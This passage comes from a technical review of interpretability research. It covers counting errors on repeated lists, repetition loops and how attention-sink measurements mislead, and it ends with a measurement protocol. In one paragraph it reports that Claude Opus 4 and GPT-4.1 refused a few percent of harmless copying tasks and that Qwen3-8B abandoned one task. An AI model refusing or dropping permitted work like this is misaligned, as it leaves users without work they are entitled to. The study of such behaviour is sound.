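Venkatesh used the logit lens to find where the wrong answer arises. The lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an earlier hidden state to see which answer ranks highest at that point. For ten apples in Llama-3.2-1B, the leading number was 12 before the MLP in layer 14 and 8 after it. The leading number changed from 10 to 14 at the layer 26 MLP in Llama-3.2-3B, and from 7 to 8 at the layer 24 MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B. All three MLPs are between 85% and 93% of the way through the network. The Qwen result is harder to interpret because its tokenizer splits "10" into two tokens, so the correct answer could not appear in the lens.

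The evidence supports the claim that the MLP pushes the output towards 8 while the count remains readable elsewhere in the hidden state. This is narrower than Venkatesh's description of these MLPs as overwriting a correct count. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's $R^2$ stayed above 0.99 after layer 14, so the count was still there. The number that the lens showed entering the MLP was 12 for every length tested from 8 to 15, so it did not follow the count.

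Venkatesh then set each Llama MLP's output to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, he also replaced the output with its average on lists of different words.

| Apples | 1B, unchanged | 1B, layer 14 zeroed | 3B, layer 26 zeroed | 3B, layer 26 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

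Removing the layer 14 MLP did not change the model's answer for ten apples, the paper's central case, but it made the previously correct answer for eight apples wrong. Other parts of the model must also push the answer towards 8.

The replacement in Llama-3.2-3B is much better evidence. With it, the model answered correctly for 8, 9 and 11 apples and was off by one for the other lengths. If Venkatesh used the same average at every length, as the description suggests, the count must have come from the rest of the model rather than from the replacement, and the original MLP output was preventing it from reaching the answer.

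The same repair may not work in other models. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of a late MLP by −0.5, which corrected 20% to 25% of the odd-length errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, even though Gemma also tended to answer with a nearby even number. Even in Qwen2.5-32B, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

### Longer runs

Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked 126 model variants to count a repeated letter in longer and longer lists, without tools. They recorded each variant's limit, the longest length at which its average error stayed below 5%. Their supplement, *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, gives limits of 2,176 for Claude 4 Opus, 608 for GPT-5.4 and 88 for GPT-4o. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B failed at the starting length of about 32. Beyond their limits,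 models often answered with round numbers such as 500.

In Gemma 3 27B, the first error came at 27 items. A linear projection of the hidden state tracked the count only up to that point. Dai and Fan conclude that the model had run out of internal states for counting. In the other studies, the count remained readable during errors. These results may not conflict, because Dai and Fan fitted the projection only to successful runs, and the probe that Ait Hou and colleagues trained on short lists also failed on longer ones. A probe fitted to runs of more than 27 items would show whether the count had disappeared.

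They also replaced hidden states to test which information the model uses. Replacing those of the repeated letters with states from a run of another length changed Gemma's answer when done in the middle layers. Replacing the final token's state changed the answer only in late layers, around layer 51 of 62. Gemma therefore seems to store the count at the repeated letters and move it to the final token much later. If Llama works the same way, the count that Venkatesh's probe read from the last token after one layer may not affect the answer.

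Copying a long run also requires counting, since the model can't work out how many copies it has already written by matching earlier text. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) of Chroma, which makes a search database for AI applications, asked models to reproduce runs of 25 to 10,000 words in which one word differed, such as "apples" among copies of "apple". Accuracy fell with length in all the models, which date from mid-2025 or earlier. Many kept repeating the common word until they reached their output limit. Claude Opus 4 refused 2.89% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 refused 2.55%, and the scores exclude refusals. On one run of 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B abandoned the task and wrote about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach.

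Models placed the odd word most accurately when it came near the beginning. Hong and colleagues don't propose a mechanism, but counting the copies would explain it, because a model has to count only nine when the odd word is tenth.

Chroma's test has no lists of different words at the same lengths, so it cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of length. Length alone may account for part of the decline. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer inputs reduce performance even when a model can retrieve all the relevant information and the input contains no distractions. In Chroma's test, the required output also grows with the input, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

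### Repetition loops in generated text

Models can also fall into repetition on their own, especially when they always generate the most probable next token. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences, and 82.5% of these prompts led to a loop. They then made a second set of prompts that already contained the looping phrase twice. Both kinds of prompt produced the same repeated text, so any difference between them had to be in the model's internal processing.

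After an ordinary opening, the model gave the repeated words a high probability from the first cycle. After copied phrases, the probability started much lower and rose sharply around the second cycle. Two attention heads promoted the loop in both conditions. Others did so in only one, such as head 12 in layer 8 after ordinary openings and head 2 in layer 10 after copied phrases. Sampling more randomly often changed the wording of loops that began in ordinary text, but loops from copied phrases tended to keep their wording.

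Part of the early difference in confidence may come from how Mahaut and Franzon chose the prompts. They kept only the ordinary openings that had led to loops, but one copy of a phrase would not necessarily start a loop. They also estimated each head's contribution from its output without removing the head, so these results do not show which heads are necessary. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the same two heads dominated in both conditions.

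Attention maps may not be the best way to find the heads that carry information about repetition. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) found that in Pythia-1B, the heads attending to earlier copies were often not the ones whose activations best distinguished repeated text from new text. Slonski suggests that heads focused on matching tokens lose much of the surrounding context, which the better detectors retain.

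## Where the measurements mislead

Gu and colleagues and Kiya and colleagues measured sink rates of zero on uniform sequences. These rates depend on the model, but also on the sequence length, the threshold, the tokenizer's settings and the quantity recorded. A poor choice of any of these can create a contrast between uniform and single-distinct-token sequences, or hide a real one.

### Length and threshold

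A head with no preference at all still gives the first position more than an equal share on average, because early positions have few alternatives. Position 1 gives itself all its attention, position 2 gives position 1 a half, and position 3 gives it a third. With perfectly even attention, the first position's average over a sequence of length $T$ is

$$\bar{\alpha}_1 = \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{T}\right) = \frac{H_T}{T}$$

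where $H_T$ stands for the sum in brackets. At length 16 this average is 0.211, so a head with no sink passes a threshold of 0.2. Kiya and colleagues' results show the effect. The table gives the even-attention average at each length, with sink rates for a uniform sequence (A A A A) and for one with an odd token in front (B A A A).

| Length | Even attention | 0.3 as a multiple of it | Llama-2-7b, A A A A, threshold 0.2 | Llama-2-7b, B A A A, threshold 0.3 | Mistral-7B-v0.3, B A A A, threshold 0.3 |
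|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.211 | 1.4 | 0.9593 | 0.8931 | 0.6684 |
| 32 | 0.127 | 2.4 | 0.0000 | 0.8243 | 0.2821 |
| 64 | 0.074 | 4.0 | 0.0000 | 0.7754 | 0.1548 |
| 128 | 0.042 | 7.1 | 0.0000 | 0.7484 | 0.0828 |
| 256 | 0.024 | 12.5 | 0.0000 | 0.7306 | 0.0385 |

At length 16 and a threshold of 0.2, the contrast reverses. Llama-2-7b's rate is slightly higher for the uniform sequence (0.959) than for the three sequences with an odd token (0.942 to 0.955). The same happens in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2-7B. Raising the threshold to 0.3 lowers Llama-2-7b's uniform rate to 0.0001 and restores the contrast.

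On 16 identical tokens, about 96% of Llama-2-7b's heads have an average between 0.2 and 0.3, close to the value for even attention. A head that attended only to the current token would average 0.06. Most heads therefore seem to have a fairly flat distance profile on this input.

The last column shows why a fixed threshold makes it hard to compare lengths. Mistral-7B-v0.3 has a clear contrast at length 16, with a rate of 0.67 for B A A A and zero for the uniform sequence, but it looks like a weak responder at length 64. Part of the decline could be arithmetic. Suppose a head always gives the first token five times as much attention as any other single token. The first position's average is then 0.47 at length 16, 0.33 at length 32 and 0.21 at length 64. The head exceeds the 0.3 threshold at the first two lengths but not the third, although its preference has not changed.

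Dividing the average by $H_T/T$ removes much of this dependence. For the same head, the ratio is 2.2 at length 16 and 2.9 at length 64. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, use a version of this ratio that they call attention enrichment. They average only over queries from the 17th position onward. In a 64-token sequence with even attention, this lowers the baseline from 0.074 to 0.028, because the first 16 queries contribute 71% of the sum $H_T$. They also average over the heads of a layer, so finding out how many heads have a sink would require computing the ratio for each head separately.

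The ratio has a ceiling of $T/H_T$, which is 4.7 at length 16 and 13.5 at length 64, so strong sinks still can't be compared across lengths. For those, it is better to work row by row and compare the first position's weight with the average weight of the others:

$$r_t = \frac{(t-1)\,\alpha_{t1}}{1-\alpha_{t1}}$$

For the head in the example, $r_t$ is 5 in every row after the first, at any length.

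Thresholds cause similar problems on ordinary text. Kiya and colleagues forced position 16 to attend only to itself and also varied the passage length. On SlimPajama, a collection of web and other text, Llama-2-7b's sink rate at that position changed as follows.

| Passage length | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
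| 128 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

Depending on the threshold, the new sink is either nearly independent of passage length or disappears as the passage grows. Many heads evidently have averages close to the 0.3 threshold, so a small change moves them across it. The forced weight of 1 from position 16 to itself also raises the average more in a short passage. If later positions give position 16 a share of 0.28, its average is 0.32 at length 32 and 0.29 at length 64.

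### When a zero hides sinks everywhere

A sink rate of zero can mean that every position has the state that normally attracts attention, so an experimenter has to record the hidden states too. The usual summary of these states, which Gu and colleagues plot, is the norm of the first position's state divided by the mean norm of the others. In a RoPE model, this ratio is always 1 for a uniform sequence, whether all positions have massive activations or none does. Absolute norms distinguish the two cases, as does the measure that Yang and Song use, which divides the largest entry in the hidden states by the median entry.

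It also matters where in the model the measurement is taken. Gu and colleagues trained a small model that normalises the hidden state at the end of each block instead of the start. It had a sink rate of 13.54%, but the massive activations appeared only before normalisation. Someone who measured only the block's output would have concluded that the model had a sink without massive activations.

Attention sinks and massive activations can also begin in different layers. With a start token moved to position 16, Kiya and colleagues found massive activations from layer 2 and a sink from layer 3 in Llama-2-7b, while in Mistral-7B-v0.3 the sink came first. Yang and Song report a larger gap on ordinary prompts. In Qwen3-8B, the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40, but massive activations appeared at layer 6 in both groups. Measuring only layer 4 would show a sink without massive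 activations in the first group and neither in the second. Recording every layer takes little compute on a sequence of 64 tokens.

### Start tokens that nobody asked for

Llama and Mistral tokenizers put a start token before the input by default, but Qwen and Pythia tokenizers do not. If a script sends 64 copies of "home" to all of these models with default settings, the Llama models get a start token followed by the copies (B A A A), while the Qwen models get a uniform sequence. If only the Llama models then had an attention sink, the result would look like a difference between model families, though the inputs also differed.

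Published sink rates for Mistral-7B are hard to compare. Gu and colleagues report 97.5% on ordinary text for version 0.1. Kiya and colleagues report 3.4% for version 0.3 without a start token and 98.3% with one. A start token could explain Gu and colleagues' high figure, but so could the difference in versions, because version 0.1 probably has a strong sink on random tokens even without a start token.

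Measuring both versions on the same passages, with and without the start token, would settle this. Until then, the two figures are not evidence of a failed replication. They are also only weak evidence for explanations based on sliding-window attention, unless the configuration file for the exact version confirms that it uses a window.

The 3.4% also makes the sink look weaker than it is. At a threshold of 0.2, the same model has a rate of 22.6% on the same text. The 3.4% therefore leaves out roughly a fifth of the model's heads, which give the first position between 2.7 and 4 times its even-attention share.

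Averaging over layers can hide a start token's effect, because in Llama models removing the token affects only the first two layers. When Peng and colleagues removed it in Llama-3.2-1B, the overall sink rate fell from 90.3% to 79.5%, which looks modest. Their figures imply that the rate in the first two of the 16 layers fell from about 82% to zero.

### Text that does not become identical tokens

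Repeating a word does not always repeat the same token. In GPT-2's tokenizer and many later ones, "home" at the start of a text and " home" after a space are different vocabulary entries, so "home home home" becomes one token followed by two copies of another. Llama 2's tokenizer inserts a space before the first word, so all three tokens are identical.

Tokenization could also explain a result that Fu and colleagues attribute to GPT-OSS's learned softmax term. On "the the the", GPT-OSS kept its sink and Llama 2 lost it. If the experimenters entered the words as text, GPT-OSS received a first token ("the") that differed from the rest (" the"), which is enough to restore the sink in several RoPE models. Bloom's result counts against this explanation, since its tokenizer also distinguishes "the" from " the" and its sink disappeared. But Bloom uses ALiBi, so it might respond differently from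 a RoPE model to a single different token. Running GPT-OSS on a sequence that repeats a single token ID would distinguish the two explanations.

Repeating a character without spaces causes a different error, because tokenizers merge common runs of characters. Llama 3's tokenizer groups digits in threes, so a string of 64 ones becomes 21 copies of "111" followed by a single "1". The sequence is then about a third of the intended length, and its last token differs from the rest. Researchers can avoid both problems by building the sequence directly from token IDs.

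### Which tokens to draw

Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens includes 256 special tokens, most of them unused placeholders. A sequence of 64 tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary has a 12% chance of containing at least one special token. Some special tokens become attention sinks wherever they appear, as the end-of-sequence token did in one of the experiments described earlier, so special tokens should be excluded from the draw.

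A probe can also mislead when its tokens are valid but unlike those the model normally receives. Amazon's Chronos models forecast time series by converting numbers into tokens, and their scaling puts nearly all input tokens between IDs 1910 and 2187. Repeated random blocks drawn from the full vocabulary gave only weak signs of induction heads in these models, while blocks drawn from this narrower range gave much stronger signs.

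Drawing tokens from a narrow range produces accidental repeats. A block of ten tokens drawn from 278 possibilities contains a duplicate about 15% of the time, which gives a copy-matching head a second target. Drawing without replacement prevents these duplicates. Adding more copies of the block also creates extra targets. In Chronos, the number of heads above a threshold of 0.3 fell as the number of repetitions grew. A head that divided its attention equally among four earlier matches would give each only 0.25 and fall below the threshold.

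Results vary even among suitable tokens. Kiya and colleagues drew new tokens for every sequence and reported averages over 100 sequences. They note that the response in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and pythia-1b depends on the tokens. An average rate of 0.15 could therefore come from a weak sink for every pair or a strong one for a few. Using the same pairs in all four kinds of sequence and reporting the spread would distinguish these cases. It would also show whether small differences, such as 0.775 for B A A A against 0.796 for A B A A in Llama-2-7b, exceed the variation due to token choice.

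### Rounding

The identical-states proof assumes exact arithmetic, but researchers often run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. In this format, 1/3 rounds to 0.33398. If the third position of a uniform sequence gives each token this weight, the weights sum to 1.002 and the position's attention output vector is 0.2% too long. The second position's weights are 1/2, which bfloat16 represents exactly. The two outputs can therefore differ slightly, and later layers may amplify the difference or round it away.

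Rounding can also erase real differences. Between 2,048 and 4,096, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 16 apart, so if a massive activation is about 3,800 and a later layer adds 5, the stored value does not change. This problem is most serious in studies of long runs, which look for tiny differences between one copy of a token and the next. Barbero and colleagues came close to this limit of precision when they compared runs of ones in Gemma 7B.

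Kiya and colleagues report large contrasts that are unlikely to be rounding errors, since several hundred heads switch from one group to the other at once. They don't specify the number format or the range of tokens they drew from, and a replication would need both. Running one uniform sequence in 32-bit precision is a quick check. In the first few layers of an ordinary RoPE model, all positions should match to about six digits. A much larger difference usually means that the input contains a start token or another token that differs from the repeated one.

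### Findings that hold on ordinary text

Ordinary text doesn't contain 64 copies of "home" in a row, so readers need to know which conclusions depend on such input. The table sorts the main findings about sinks by where researchers have tested them.

| Finding | Ordinary text | Repeated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The first position can be a sink without a start token | Kiya and colleagues, Peng and colleagues | Kiya and colleagues |
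| A random RoPE index for the first key hardly weakens the sink | Kiya and colleagues | No test |
| A later position that attends only to itself becomes a sink | Kiya and colleagues, Li and colleagues | No test |
| GPT-2's sink depends on the first position vector | Ran-Milo and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
| The sink disappears in RoPE models when all tokens are equal | Not possible | Gu and colleagues, Kiya and colleagues |
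| A position can divide its attention and still have massive activations, if the values are equal | Not possible | Kiya and colleagues |
| A long run of one token comes to resemble a first token | Not possible | Yona and colleagues |

The case for the causal mask therefore doesn't depend on strange input. The normal first-position sink also varies little across kinds of ordinary text. At thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, Gu and colleagues found nearly the same sink rates in all 17 domains of the Pile, a large collection of training text.

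The narrower claim, that an unmixed value matters more than concentrated attention, depends mainly on evidence from repeated tokens. The algebra behind the last three rows holds for any token, so the unusual input doesn't undermine it. It is uncertain whether the claim extends from exactly equal values to text, where the values that a position averages are never quite the same. Li and colleagues ran the closest test on ordinary input when they amplified a token's distance from the average value.

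### Older models and newer attention designs

The five models Kiya and colleagues studied date from 2023 and 2024, and none has more than 8 billion parameters. All five use ordinary softmax attention without an output gate or a learned sink term. Yang and Song also observed sinks in Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3-12B and two GLM models with 32 billion parameters, but they used ordinary prompts. Repeated-token tests of newer designs are scarce. For models with a learned sink term, the only evidence seems to be Fu and colleagues' attention maps of GPT-OSS.

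Such models need different measurements. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, calls the learned term a phantom key. If the phantom takes half of a head's attention and the first token takes half of the rest, the first token's weight is only 0.25, and the usual threshold would miss the sink. One should therefore report both the phantom's share and the first token's share of what remains. This is worth doing for each head, because *MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports that the first-token sink survived mainly in heads where the learned term received little attention.

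Only some of GPT-OSS's layers can attend to the whole text, and the others have a window of 128 tokens. Yang and Song therefore evaluated the sink in the full-attention layers when they used 256-token prompts. A 64-token probe fits inside the window, but with probes longer than 128 tokens, an average over all layers would fall because of the window rather than the tokens. In Qwen3.6-27B, sinks can appear, disappear and reappear from layer to layer, so measuring a single layer could miss them.

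Gated attention multiplies a head's values or output by a learned number, so the head can contribute little when its output isn't useful. The identical-states proof still holds if the gate depends only on the value or the current hidden state, because every copy then has the same gate $g$ and the output is $gv$ at every position. Uniform sequences therefore remain a valid probe of these models, whereas a learned softmax term breaks the proof. Attention maps are less informative for gated models because they don't show the gate. A head that gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and has a gate of 0.05 passes on only 4.5% of that token's value.

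Whether a gated model has a sink depends on the type of gate. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, gates that depended on the current hidden state eliminated sinks when each head or channel had its own gate. One gate shared by all heads at a token raised the sink rate, and a fixed gate did not suppress the sink. Wang found that a gate computed from the value alone also leaves the sink in place. If a gated model has no sink on ordinary text, a sink rate of zero on both A A A A and B A A A provides no evidence about unmixed values.

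Small models trained for such comparisons also vary widely between runs. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) measured attention on sink tokens in several runs of one standard architecture and found values from 0.089 to 0.455, although the runs differed only in random seed. Adding a gate lowered the average by 0.055, far less than this spread, and the paper rightly calls the comparison inconclusive. It also reports that the gates had not learned to close. In a 15-billion-parameter model with the same mechanism, the average gate value was 0.116 and attention to the first token fell by a factor of more than nine. Studies of gated models should therefore record gate values and use several training runs.

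### A protocol for a sound comparison

1. Record the exact model version, the number format, and any sliding window, gate or learned sink term.
2. Choose at least 100 pairs of ordinary tokens, excluding special tokens and any that the model rarely receives. Use the same pairs for A A A A, B A A A, A B A A and A A B A.
3. Build every sequence from token numbers, with no start token, and inspect the numbers that reach the model. Then repeat the test with a start token as a separate condition.
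4. Run one uniform sequence in 32-bit precision and confirm that all positions have the same hidden states, unless the model's design breaks the proof.
5. Measure ordinary text and random distinct tokens at the same length, to establish that the model has a sink to lose.
6. Record the attention to every position in every head and layer. Report it relative to even attention, and add up the shares of identical tokens at the front, which can divide a sink between them.
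7. Record absolute hidden-state norms and the largest entries at every position and layer.
8. Repeat the comparison at lengths of 16, 64 and 256 and at several thresholds, and report the spread across token pairs as well as the mean.
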